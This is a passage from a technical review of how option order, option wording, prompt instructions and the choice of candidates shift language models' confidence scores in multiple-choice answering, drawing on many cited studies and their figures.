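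Accuracy on TruthfulQA changed by a net five questions out of 817, so many more answers could have changed. In the Canberra example, option order determines which answer is chosen, yet removing the letter preference would raise accuracy only from 37.5% to 40%, because the two leading answers were almost equally likely to be right.

A simpler explanation for the AUROC result is that the score was barely better than chance to begin with, so removing noise couldn't improve it much. Ren and colleagues' result suggests that order wasn't the main fault in their score, but it is weak evidence about scores that do contain useful information. They also didn't report how much the scores on individual questions changed.

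### Close calls

According to the multiplication rule, reordering can change which of two answers scores higher only if the ratio of their content weights is smaller than the ratio of the model's preferences for two of the letters. Canberra's weight is 1.14 times Sydney's, and even the closest letters, B and C, differ by a factor of 1.25, so whichever of the two cities is listed first scores higher. Perth can't beat Canberra in any order, because Canberra's weight is 4 times Perth's and the largest ratio between letters, A to D, is 2.67.

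This fits the finding that answers flip more often when the top two letter probabilities are close. The gap between those probabilities distinguished questions that flipped from those that didn't with a median AUROC of 0.85. It was more informative for accurate models. When Ok and colleagues divided their combinations of model and benchmark into thirds by accuracy, the AUROC was 0.78 in the least accurate third and 0.91 in the most accurate. These results may be partly circular, because the option order used to measure the gap also counts towards the flip. Excluding that order's answer from the flip count still gave an AUROC of 0.82 on benchmarks with at least four options.

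But a wide gap is a poor guarantee that an answer is right, because many wrong answers have one too. The gap worked well for separating questions whose answers flipped from those with a stable right answer (0.88), but much less well for separating them from those with a stable wrong answer (0.70).

In *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (2025) tested models at three levels of uncertainty. They used 7,609 reading questions in Italian and had Gemini 2 write a plausible wrong answer to each. In the easiest version, the model sees a passage that contains the right answer. In the next, it sees only the question and the two options. In the hardest, both options are irrelevant, much like a candidate list with no right answer. The table shows the percentage of the time each model picked the designated answer when it came first and when it came second.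 In the last column, the designated answer is one of the two irrelevant options.

| Model | With passage | Without passage | Both options irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.0 / 84.6 | 66.2 / 28.8 | 64.8 / 10.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 91.8 / 90.7 | 69.5 / 66.2 | 41.1 / 59.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 93.0 / 90.9 | 76.5 / 61.2 | 61.6 / 26.2 |
| Gemini 2 | 93.0 / 91.3 | 69.3 / 76.2 | 25.6 / 52.2 |
| Phi-4-14B | 92.3 / 91.2 | 63.7 / 76.1 | 70.5 / 28.8 |

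Option order made a difference of about two points or less for every model except Llama when the passage was included, and 18 to 54 points when the options were irrelevant. Labruna and colleagues call this growth exponential, but three steps are too few to show that, and some of Llama's gap comes from replies that picked neither option. Order still clearly mattered more with irrelevant options, but this result is about answers rather than confidence, because Labruna and colleagues didn't record probabilities.

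Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Consider, Then Choose*, tested Qwen3-8B on 600 classification questions with 20 options each. They first asked the model about each option separately, with a yes-or-no question that option order can't affect, and turned the replies into a share for each option. They then listed all the options under letters and shuffled them once. The shuffle changed 7% of answers when the leading option's share was at least 0.999, and more than a third when it was below 0.8.

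Taken at face value, the letter probabilities were misleading. The top letter's average probability stayed between 93% and 99.5% across these groups, so a threshold of 0.9 would have accepted many answers that one shuffle could overturn. These high averages are compatible with Ok and colleagues' result, because even small differences between high probabilities can rank questions by how likely their answers are to flip.

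Longer lists also made answers less stable. The flip rate rose from about 5% with two options to about 18% with 20, and more questions became uncertain as the lists grew. Order should therefore matter more when someone samples more candidates in the hope of including the right one.

Huang and colleagues also found a problem with the multiplication rule. Under that rule, shuffling unlikely options can't change how the leading ones rank against each other, as long as the leading ones keep their letters. They kept Qwen's top three options in place and shuffled only the other 17, which changed 15.3% of answers. Shuffling only the top three changed 14.0%, and shuffling everything changed 17.8%. The arrangement of the whole list seems to affect how the model compares the leading options. Phi-4's results above suggest the same, since the model leaned towards the second option without the passage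 and towards the first when both options were irrelevant. A fixed preference for each letter is therefore a useful but rough approximation.

### Disagreement between orders as a warning sign

If order mostly changes uncertain answers, asking again in another order might help find the wrong ones. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, tested this on two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, with 8,398 benchmark questions. They asked each question in its original order and again with the options shifted by one place. Their main score is the probability that the model gives, in the second order, to the answer it chose in the first. They compared it with entropy, which measures how evenly the letter probabilities are spread in the first order alone. The table gives the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers on the half of the questions held out for testing.

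| Score | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy in the first order | 0.682 | 0.767 |
| Whether the answer flipped | 0.657 | 0.705 |
| First answer's probability in the second order | 0.732 | 0.809 |
| Both orders' probabilities combined | 0.742 | 0.815 |

Disagreement between the two orders is informative, but whether the answer changes is a worse signal than the entropy already available from the first run. A yes-or-no measure of change treats a small shift in probability and a complete reversal alike. The answer's probability in the second order preserves that difference and improves AUROC by four or five points.

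The improvement seems to come from the new order rather than from the second reading itself. Khan and T also took a second reading in the same order from a slightly compressed copy of each model, and it did no better than entropy. On the smaller model, the compressed copy's score had a rank correlation of 0.83 with entropy, compared with 0.47 for the score from the second order, so the second order added more new information. It helped even among the third of answers with the lowest entropy, 29.5% of which were wrong. The AUROC for these answers was 0.755, compared with 0.673 for entropy.

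Using a second option order modestly improved selective answering. When the smaller model answered only its most confident half of the questions, accuracy was 66.2% with the second-order score and 62.3% with entropy. It didn't improve calibration. After a simple recalibration on other questions, ECE was 0.014 without the second order and 0.025 with it, a difference within the margin of error. A second pass also takes more compute, and in a system that could send doubtful questions from the smaller model to the larger one, entropy alone gave better results for the same total compute. Khan and T used options written by people, so the gain may differ for a model's own sampled answers.

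Asking a question repeatedly with the options in the same order is no substitute for shuffling them. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) sampled 50 answers to each of 48 graduate-level science questions in the original order and in two shuffled ones. The majority answer kept the same content across the orders on only 35% of questions for GPT-4.1-mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. A model can therefore give the same answer many times partly because of the option's position. The sample is small, but the instability is still large enough to matter.

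A confidence score that stays steady when the options are reordered can still be uninformative. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) tested a reasoning model's stated confidence under four rotations of the options. The stated confidence barely changed, but it was close to 0.9 for almost every answer, so it could do little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### Reasoning before the letter

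When a model reasons before choosing, the letter probability mostly reflects the conclusion it has already written. The overall chance of a letter is an average over all the reasoning the model might have written:

p(letter | question) = Σ p(reasoning | question) × p(letter | question, reasoning)

Suppose the model reasons before answering, and concludes that the capital is Canberra about 60% of the time and Sydney about 40% of the time. A script that reads the letter probability does so after only one line of reasoning. If that reasoning ends with "so the capital is Sydney", the letter for Sydney gets a probability near one, although the model reaches that answer only about 40% of the time.

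Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, had seven models answer each MMLU question twice, once by giving a letter immediately and once by reasoning first. Every model was more confident after reasoning, and confidence rose more on wrong answers than on right ones. Part of that difference may be a ceiling effect, since confidence in the right answers started closer to 1 and had less room to rise.

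Reasoning also improved accuracy, which can hide worse calibration. With reasoning, ECE rose from 0.11 to 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B but fell from 0.13 to 0.11 for GPT-4o. Fu and colleagues then looked only at questions where a model gave the same answer with and without reasoning, so its accuracy was identical. On these questions, ECE rose in all seven models, from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama and from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o. This is good evidence that reasoning itself inflates the score, although the effect was much smaller in the strongest model.

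High scores could still rank right answers above wrong ones, as in one pair of examples that Fu and colleagues describe, where the wrong answer got 0.94 and the right one 0.99. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested ranking in models that answer questions about images. The probability of the answer's tokens was often among the best confidence scores when the models didn't use reasoning, but it ranked answers worse when they did, even where accuracy improved. In one example, the model's confidence rose as its reasoning settled on a length of three inches, although the correct answer was two.

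Longer reasoning doesn't explain the inflation, since Welch and colleagues found that it went with lower confidence on average. Instead, confidence rose when the reasoning already implied the answer. Agreement among ten separately sampled answers stayed reliable and often improved, which makes sense because each sample involves a new line of reasoning.

When a model reasons before answering, option order may change fewer answers, but when it does change one, an option's score can drop from nearly one to nearly zero. Averaging such scores over several orders is then little more than counting how often the model chose each option.

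### Separating sharpness from position preference

A score of 0.95 may reflect knowledge, a favoured position or a general tendency towards extreme probabilities. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, try to separate these with a model from psychometrics, the statistics of testing people. They fitted it to the letter probabilities of 189 language models on 31,554 questions. Its central formula gives each option a log score:

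log score = s × (a × θ + c + δ)

Here θ is the language model's ability, a is how strongly the option's appeal changes with ability, and c is the option's basic appeal to all models. Each model also has its own δ, which is its preference for the option's place in the list, and its own s, which is its sharpness, or how extreme its probabilities are. Converting the log scores into probabilities that add up to one gives the predicted response.

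Sharpness, s, works like the inverse of temperature, 1/T. Doubling it in the Canberra example would raise Canberra's score in the original order from 0.55 to 0.74. In the reverse order, Sydney would still score highest, at 0.43 instead of 0.34. Lowering sharpness can make confidence less extreme, but no change in sharpness can undo a position preference.

The harder a question is relative to a language model's ability, the more the full model's prediction shifts from the formula above towards that language model's own pattern of guessing among positions. This matches the evidence that order matters most when the language model is unsure.

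Fei and colleagues tested the model on responses it had not been fitted to. It predicted the chosen option 70.7% of the time, compared with 65.7% for a version without sharpness, position preference or fallback. Removing any one of the three lowered the figure only to between 70.4% and 70.6%. The three seem to overlap considerably, so it would be risky to treat a language model's estimated sharpness or position preference as a measure of that factor alone.

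The method also has trouble estimating position preference because it uses only one option order for each question. If every language model favoured A to the same degree, the fit could attribute most of that preference to the basic appeal, c, of the options at A. The estimated δ therefore mainly measures a model's preference relative to the other models, and it could be near zero for a model with a strong preference that the rest share. Asking the same questions in several orders would separate position preference from the options' appeal, but Fei and colleagues set out to avoid the extra queries this requires.

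## How the wording of options and instructions changes confidence

The same question and candidates can be worded in many ways. An option could read "Canberra" or "the city of Canberra", and the instruction could ask for "the correct answer" or "your best guess". These changes don't affect which answer is right, so ideally they wouldn't change the confidence score either.

Wording is harder to test than order. Reordering a list keeps every word in it, whereas rewording an option can add or remove information.

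### Paraphrased options

In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and had Claude write several paraphrases of each answer option. When they replaced only the right option with the paraphrase the model found most probable, accuracy on ARC rose by about 8 points for the smallest model and 14 for the other two. (The paper's introduction gives a smaller gain of 5 to 8 points.) Replacing only the wrong options in the same way lowered accuracy by 12 or 13 points.

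Picking the most probable of several wordings almost guarantees a higher score for an option, so the method is likely to produce large effects. But when every option got its most probable wording, the English models' accuracy changed by only about three points or less.

A comparison between two of the small English models is more convincing. Both were trained on the same documents, but for one model the documents had first been translated into Spanish and back. On ARC-Easy, the model trained on the original text scored 2.3 points higher with the benchmark's own wording, but only 0.1 points higher when each option was given its best wording. The two models probably had about the same knowledge, but training on the original text made one better suited to the benchmark's phrasing.

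Janeiro and colleagues scored the text of each option, so an unusual word lowered the score directly. Scoring the probability of the option's letter avoids this, although wording can still affect whether the model matches an option to the answer it would otherwise give. The effect on letter probabilities is probably smaller, but they didn't measure it.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, asked five open models to state the probability that a given answer to a TriviaQA question was correct. They presented each correct answer in two accepted forms, such as a standard name and an alias. On average, the models were 11.4 points more confident in the standard form. They rated the standard form only 7.4 points above a plausible wrong answer, and they rated the alias 1.9 points below the wrong answer. Familiarity is a likely reason, since the standard form matched the models'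 own correct answers in 77% of cases and the alias in 18%.

In multiple-choice recasting, the candidates are usually the model's own samples, so the wrong ones also use wording familiar to the model. This makes the comparison fairer, but familiar wording is then a poor guide to whether an answer is right.

### Longer options

In *Stress Testing Generalization*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) kept the options in order and had GPT-4o lengthen them without adding hints. For example, "Paris" might gain a clause about its art and food. They then replaced either the right option or one wrong option with its longer version. The table shows MMLU accuracy in per cent.

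| Model | Original | Right option longer | One wrong option longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.3 | 89.0 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.5 | 85.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85.4 | 94.1 | 75.6 |
| GPT-4o | 85.2 | 89.7 | 83.3 |

All the models favoured longer options, GPT-4o least. The researchers checked 100 rewrites by hand and found a problem in only one. However, GPT-4o had the right answer when it wrote the rewrites, so they may contain subtle hints. Lengthening the right option to more than 20 words raised Llama's accuracy by 18.5 points, while lengthening a wrong option that much lowered it by only 3.9 points. Some of this difference is expected, because a given wrong option often isn't the model's second choice, but hints in the right options could also explain it.

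These results are about accuracy, but *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas, 2026) also looked at letter probabilities, in models that identify birds, dogs and other subjects from pictures. On birds, with options that described the species without naming it, GPT-4o was right 92.8% of the time when the right option was long and the others short, and 45.2% when the right option was short and the others long. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the figures were 80.0% and 54.5%. Content was not fully fixed, since the long options list more visible features. But extra detail should make a wrong description easier to rule out, so it seems unlikely to explain why the models chose long wrong options.

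On 200 bird questions with a short right option and three long wrong ones, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's late layers gave the right option's letter an average probability of 0.10 on the 144 questions the model got wrong and 0.73 on the 56 it got right. The average over all 200 was about 0.28, barely above the 0.25 of a blind guess, although the model was right 65% of the time when all the options were long.

Long wrong options therefore seem to draw probability away from the right one. Their effect on the reported confidence is less clear. Atabuzzaman and colleagues average the probabilities of the three wrong options (0.31 each when the model was wrong), so the probability of the option the model picked can't be seen. In the single example they describe, the model gave 0.65 to a long wrong option and 0.31 to the short right one, so the wrong answer would pass a confidence threshold of 0.6.

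Correcting for length afterwards is difficult. Length normalisation raised the same model's accuracy from 26.6% to 41.9% when the right option was short, but lowered it from 93.4% to 85.8% when the right option was long. With sampled candidates, asking for short answers seems simpler.

### The instruction before the answer

Kim and Kang's main experiment changes only the text before an answer. They ran five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets, which gives 20 settings. Each model first answered in free text after a prompt that asked for its best guess and the probability that the guess was right. Kim and Kang then kept fixed the answer, its stated probability and its label as right or wrong. They fed the answer back after different prompts and computed its length-normalised likelihood, or token score.

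The mean token score rose from 0.149 when the answer followed a bare question and "Answer:" to 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had produced it. AUROC rose in all 20 settings, from 0.568 to 0.757 overall, so the prompt also changed how the answers ranked.

They added the parts of the prompt one at a time to find out which part mattered. Each cell below gives two results, the first for when the model's reply starts with "Answer:" and the second for when it starts with "Guess:".

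| Prompt | Mean token score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.185 / 0.229 | 0.549 / 0.611 |
| Asks for a short guess only | 0.562 / 0.582 | 0.722 / 0.719 |
| Full prompt without the request for a probability | 0.608 / 0.663 | 0.742 / 0.759 |
| Full prompt | 0.612 / 0.732 | 0.709 / 0.757 |

Most of the change comes from asking for a short guess, probably because a chat model tends to answer a bare question with a full sentence. Asked for the capital of Australia, it gives a low probability to a reply that starts with just "Canberra", even if it would almost always name Canberra in a full sentence. The score then partly measures whether the answer is in the expected format. Results from models without chat training fit this explanation, since their AUROC rose in only 9 of 20 settings. In four larger chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, it rose every time.

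The effect of one part of the prompt depends on the other parts. Asking for a short guess raised AUROC by 0.173 when the reply started with "Answer:" but by only 0.109 when it started with "Guess:".

Average ECE was almost the same after the bare question (0.309) and the full prompt (0.308) because it doesn't distinguish scores that are too low from scores that are too high. The confidence score was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 settings after the bare question and above accuracy in all 20 after the full prompt. A correction fitted under one prompt didn't help under the other, and in every setting it did worse than a correction fitted under that other prompt.

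The choice of prompt can also change which kind of confidence looks better. The stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.702, which is higher than the token score's AUROC after a bare question but lower than it is after the full prompt.

An answer tends to score higher under the prompt that produced it, because the model generates tokens that are probable under that prompt. When two prompts led to different answers, the answer from the full prompt scored 0.318 higher than the other one under the full prompt. This effect doesn't explain the better ranking, because AUROC also rose for answers produced by the short-guess prompt, from 0.573 after the bare question to 0.730 after the full prompt.

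### Instructions before a lettered list

Those results are for free-form answers. Kim and Kang also tested the models on questions with four lettered options, taken from MMLU and SciQ, a set of science exam questions. They compared a prompt that asks only for a letter with one that asks for a letter and a probability. On average, the token score's ECE changed by 0.071 and its AUROC by 0.043. Without Qwen3.5-9B, whose ECE changed by 0.343 on SciQ and 0.148 on MMLU, the average ECE change was only 0.027.

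These changes are much smaller than the free-form ones, but much of the apparent stability comes from leaving out the bare question. The two prompts compared here are more alike because both already tell the model how to answer. In the closest free-form comparison, between the short-guess prompt and the full prompt, ECE changed by 0.113 and AUROC by 0.050. Lettered options may therefore make calibration somewhat less sensitive to the instruction, while ranking looks about equally sensitive.

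The format around the list of options also affects confidence. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) read the letter probabilities of six chat models on MMLU with and without the chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into turns. Adding the template and slightly changing the opening line raised accuracy by an average of 1.1 points, but also raised ECE by 0.027. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy barely changed, from 68.8% to 69.1%, while ECE rose from 0.118 to 0.167.

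### Whose answer it is

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues mainly tested whether a model gives an answer higher confidence when the conversation presents it as the model's own. They placed each of the four options to an MMLU question, in turn, either in the model's earlier reply or in the user's message. They then asked for confidence in three ways: P(True), a percentage, and a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high".

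Averaged over six open models, confidence was higher for the "own" answer by 15.8 points with P(True), 18.1 with percentages and 26.8 with the verbal scale. The corresponding differences for GPT-5.2 were 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points. Sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, would predict the opposite.

The effect also appeared without a list of options. Across the models, it averaged 19.5 points on GSM8K (a set of school maths problems), 10.9 on TruthfulQA and 19.6 on an open-ended version of MMLU.

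Authorship may not explain all of this effect. For percentages and the verbal scale, one prompt asks about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", and their opening instructions also differ. These differences could account for some of the effect, given how much Kim and Kang's instructions changed the token score.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's, which lowered average ECE on MMLU by 10 to 26 points. But they computed that ECE over all four options, only one of which is right, so almost anything that lowers confidence will lower it. The open-ended tests avoid this problem, and average ECE still fell by 6 to 18 points. The method therefore seems to reduce overconfidence, but without AUROC results it is unclear whether the method helps separate right answers from wrong ones.

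The effect of introducing candidates as the model's own earlier answers may partly cancel in a lettered list. If the prompt introduces all of them this way and their probabilities rise by the same proportion, rescaling the letter probabilities removes the increase. Marking only one candidate as the model's own would be riskier.

Models can also be more confident in their own answers without being told who wrote them. When Kim and Kang supplied answers without naming the source, the models gave their own wrong answers 4.4 points more confidence than another model's wrong answers to the same questions.

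### Close variants and frontier models

Strong models can answer very consistently when a question is reworded. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), eight of nine models gave the same answer to every paraphrase of questions about values, while people did so about 85% of the time. On questions with right answers, however, prompt changes that preserve meaning lowered frontier models' accuracy by up to 12% in Brittlebench, a 2026 benchmark cited by Janeiro and colleagues.

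*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions arranged in families of four close variants. The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

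This drop is weak evidence about the effect of wording, and none of these tests measured confidence. As Faisal notes, the variants may change the objects or layout as well as the words. Some drop would also occur if wording had no effect, because four independent answers that are each right 97% of the time are all right only 89% of the time.

### Is there a neutral wording?

A developer can avoid favoring any option order by averaging confidence scores over every possible order. This doesn't work for wording, because the possible wordings can't all be listed and some are plainly worse than others.

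Kim and Kang conclude that no context is neutral and that the choice of context should depend on how the score will be used. If a system scores its own answers to decide whether to give them, it should compute the scores and set its threshold using the prompt that produced the answers. Keeping the wording constant also makes results comparable. *AlienBench* (2026), which tests the originality of models' descriptions of alien creatures, tried five rewordings of its prompt and advises against comparing scores obtained with different wordings.

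Testing several wordings of a question helps because a model's answer to any one of them may be unrepresentative. In an example from *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026), Qwen3-8B got an easy algebra question wrong in its original form but gave the reference answer to all seven variants that kept its meaning. On a harder question about a checkerboard, its answers to the seven variants were spread over four letters. Using several wordings would have corrected the first answer and shown that the second might be unreliable.

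Confidence also depends on how scores from different wordings are combined. Janeiro and colleagues use each option's highest-scoring wording because they are testing for knowledge of a fact in any form. This is reasonable for measuring knowledge but not confidence, since the highest of several noisy scores will tend to be too high. Averaging avoids this problem, but the result depends on which wordings are included. The mean token scores from all eight of Kim and Kang's combinations average 0.52. Without the two combinations that have no instruction, the average is 0.63, and there is no way to tell from the scores alone which set is right.

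For a system in use, there is a stronger case for choosing one fixed wording, and checking calibration and thresholds with that prompt, than for averaging scores over several wordings. Including a prompt with an AUROC of 0.55 in the average could easily make a good score worse. Other reasonable wordings are still useful as a test, because if a decision changes when "the correct answer" becomes "your best guess", the original score is not enough to support it.

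## Which candidates are on the list, and what happens when none is right

The probability a model assigns to an answer's letter measures how likely that answer is relative to the others listed. Adding or removing another answer therefore changes its score, even when its wording and letter stay the same.

The table shows three short lists. As before, each answer has a content weight for how plausible it is. Here there is no letter preference, so an answer's letter probability is its share of its list's total weight.

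| Candidates | Weights | Letter probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, wrong answer | 3, 1 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| Right answer, paraphrase of it, wrong answer | 3, 3, 1 | 0.43, 0.43, 0.14 |
| Three wrong answers | 0.03, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 |

The paraphrase in the second list cuts the right answer's score from 0.75 to 0.43, although a paraphrase is no reason to doubt the answer. In the third list, the best wrong answer scores 0.60, even though its weight is only a hundredth of the right answer's. A system with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold the right answer in the second list and give a wrong one in the third. Temperature scaling can't correct this, because the wrong answer in the third list scores higher than the right answer in the second at every temperature.

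### Several right answers

Ren and colleagues use the term "probability dispersion" for the effect in the second list. Paraphrases can cause it, and so can questions with several right answers, such as a request to name a painkiller.

One remedy is to remove duplicates before building the list, as Ren and colleagues did. Exact text matching removes a second "Canberra" but keeps "the city of Canberra". Using a model to compare meanings catches more paraphrases, but it takes extra calls and can merge answers that differ. If a paraphrase gets through, adding the two letter probabilities may not restore the original score. In the example they add up to 0.86. They would add up to the original 0.75 only if the model had split that probability between the two versions.

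Removing duplicates can also discard useful information, because agreement among the samples is evidence about the answer. When all the samples agree, only one candidate is left, and rescaling gives it a probability of 1 however little probability its letter received, so the score provides no evidence about the answer.

Different right answers aren't duplicates, so this remedy doesn't help with the painkiller question. Leaving out the rescaling, as Ren and colleagues did for their confidence score, helps only when the model gives much of its probability to tokens outside the list. A model that follows the instruction to reply with a letter puts nearly all its probability on the listed letters, and two right answers still share it.

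*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) measures how this kind of splitting affects confidence in free-form answers. Its benchmark, MACE, has 12,000 factual questions in six domains, including awards, rivers and mathematical concepts. Each question has one, two, four or six right answers, and the questions follow the same templates throughout. One template, for example, asks for one person who won a given award between two years. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, in per cent.

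| | 1 right answer | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Agreement among samples | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
| Confidence from the answer's token probabilities | 77.6 | 76.4 | 73.0 | 71.0 |
| P(True) | 79.2 | 79.0 | 76.8 | 75.4 |
| P(True), other candidates shown | 88.1 | 87.8 | 87.1 | 87.8 |

The questions get easier as the number of right answers grows, but most of the confidence scores fall. Agreement among samples falls most, because samples with different right answers count as disagreement. P(True), which scores one answer at a time, changes much less.

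Agreement also fell more for the 70B version of Llama (15.4 points) than for the 8B version (5.6 points). The researchers suggest that larger models have learned more of the right answers and so alternate among more of them. If so, probability dispersion should become a bigger problem as models improve.

Their remedy is to sample several answers and add up the probabilities of generating each one. On questions with one right answer, this sum had an AUROC of 80.5%, about the same as agreement among samples (80.2%). On a mixture of all four question types, the sum's AUROC fell to 76.7%, slightly above the 75.3% for agreement.

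In one variant, Wang and colleagues rescaled each question's answer probabilities to add up to one. The total was then the same for every question, so its AUROC was exactly 50%, no better than chance. Rescaled letter probabilities also add up to one for every question, so their total can't be used to tell questions apart either.

The unscaled sum gives every answer to a question the same score, so if a model regularly produces one right answer and one wrong answer, both get a high score. The tests also used mostly short factual answers, so it is unclear how well the method works on longer ones.

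### More rivals, and better ones

If the weights stay fixed, adding a wrong answer to a list always lowers the right answer's share, but it can raise the reported confidence, which is the largest share on the list. If a right answer has a weight of 3 and a wrong one has a weight of 1, the system reports the right answer with a confidence of 0.75. Adding a wrong answer with a weight of 16 reduces the right answer's share to 0.15, and the system reports the new answer with a confidence of 0.80.

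In *Self-Ensemble*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on QASC, a set of science questions with eight options, and made shorter versions by leaving out wrong options. Average accuracy fell from 89.9% with two options to 82.0% with four, 72.1% with six and 66.8% with eight. Confidence was highest with two options on questions the models answered correctly, and with eight on questions they got wrong.

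The researchers describe this as underconfidence in right answers and overconfidence in wrong ones. The first label is doubtful, because accuracy also fell as the lists grew, so some loss of confidence was appropriate. The groups of right and wrong answers also contain different questions at each list length. A question that a model answers correctly with two options and wrongly with eight moves from one group to the other, which changes the averages even if nothing else does.

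In their main example, Llama-3-8B was asked what a vehicle causes. It chose "air pollution" from four options but "negative feedback" from eight, although both answers were on both lists. In the longer list, "negative feedback" had also moved from D to A and "air pollution" from B to H, so a preference for certain letters or positions could have caused the change.

Self-Ensemble, the method that gives the paper its name, splits a long list into short ones. For a question with eight options, it works as follows:

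1. Divide the options at random into two groups of four.
2. Ask the question once for each group and read the letter probabilities.
3. Repeat with new random groups, 20 times in all.
4. Average the probabilities each option received, and choose the option with the highest average.

To save time, the researchers put all the groups into one prompt and changed the model's attention so that it processed each group independently of the others. Averaged over QASC, TruthfulQA and a set of biology questions, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.7% for Llama-3-8B, from 46.9% to 58.5% for Mistral-7B and from 61.0% to 68.1% for Qwen2-7B.

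Some of this gain may come from the random grouping, which also shuffles the options and so averages out position preferences. The researchers compared the method with ordinary scoring and two calibration methods, but not with averaging scores from the full list over several random orders. That comparison would show how much the shorter lists contribute.

The average can also mislead when used as a confidence score. Suppose one option has a weight of 3 and the other seven each have a weight of 1. The leading option scores 3 ÷ 10, or 0.30, on the full list. It scores 3 ÷ 6 in any group of four that includes it, so its average is 0.50. The averages of all eight options add up to two instead of one, because each group's scores are calculated from that group's own total. The leading option would still average 0.50 if all eight options were wrong.

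Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that wrong options improve calibration. Models answered each SimpleQA question first in free form, then with a shuffled list of the right answer and three wrong ones written by GPT-4o-mini. With the list, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 35.1% to 73.4% and its ECE fell from 0.450 to 0.037. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 5.6% to 44.6% and its ECE fell from 0.799 to 0.367.

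These numbers suggest that confidence changed little. If GPT-4o was overconfident throughout on the open questions, its average confidence there was about 80%. With the list, it must have been between 70% and 77%. For Llama, the same reasoning gives about 86% on the open questions and 81% with the list. Calibration improved mainly because accuracy rose towards confidence that was already high.

Chhikara compared open questions with lists that always contained the right answer, while Xu and colleagues compared short lists with long ones. Chhikara's gain depends on someone putting the right answer on the list. When a model fills the list with its own samples, as in multiple-choice recasting, the right answer may well be missing, especially on questions as hard as these.

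Longer lists can also improve calibration while making the scores worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) tested models including GPT-2 and found that confidence fell faster than accuracy as the number of options grew. This reduced calibration error, which levelled off at 15 to 20 options for larger models. An overconfident model can become better calibrated just by giving every answer less confidence, so this finding doesn't contradict Xu and colleagues' results, which concern the difference between right and wrong answers.

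The plausibility of the wrong options seems to matter more than their number, at least for accuracy. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) combined the options from several questions about the same passage, so that a model had to find the answers to five questions in one list of 20 options. Accuracy fell from 95.5% to 92.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 70.4% to 46.7% for Qwen2.5-7B.

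To test whether the length of the list was the cause, they kept the 20 options but replaced every wrong one with a correct answer to a question about a different passage. All eleven text models then did at least as well as with the original four options. The longer list did not hurt performance when the extra answers were easy to rule out.

Eltahir and colleagues conclude that weaker models get many ordinary multiple-choice questions right by eliminating bad options. They didn't measure confidence, but elimination could also inflate the probability a model assigns to an option's letter. An answer can get a high score because the other options are poor, even if the model has little evidence that it is right.

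### How the list is made

When a question is recast as multiple choice, the candidate answers are usually sampled one at a time. If a model gives a right answer on 20% of tries, four independent samples include at least one right answer 59% of the time, and ten samples do 89% of the time. If it gives a right answer on only 5% of tries, four samples include one just 19% of the time. More samples help, but they also add wrong answers and paraphrases.

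The alternative is to ask for several different answers in a single reply. This guarantees some variety and takes only one call, but each answer depends on the ones before it. If the question has only one right answer and the model gives it first, the model has to make up wrong answers to fill the remaining places. This may be why Ren and colleagues got worse answers with this method.

In another experiment, the model critiqued and revised each sampled answer to improve the candidates before they went on the list. On TruthfulQA, this raised the accuracy of the plain multiple-choice method from 58.3% to 64.9%, but its confidence scores became slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC falling from 53.2% to 50.4%.

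When a model writes the whole list, it may also put the best answer in a predictable place. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, had ten language models write multiple-choice questions about school subjects and news articles. Llama models tended to put the right answer at A on the school subjects. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended to put it at B, and Gemini models at B or C. Almost all the models put it at D too rarely.

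Removing the letters didn't solve the problem, because the right answers then shifted towards the first position. Asking for a balanced distribution worked well for some reasoning models, including DeepSeek-Reasoner and Gemini 3 Pro, but less well for smaller models. The model's internal state held some information about the answer's position before the model had written any options, so the position may be partly settled by then.

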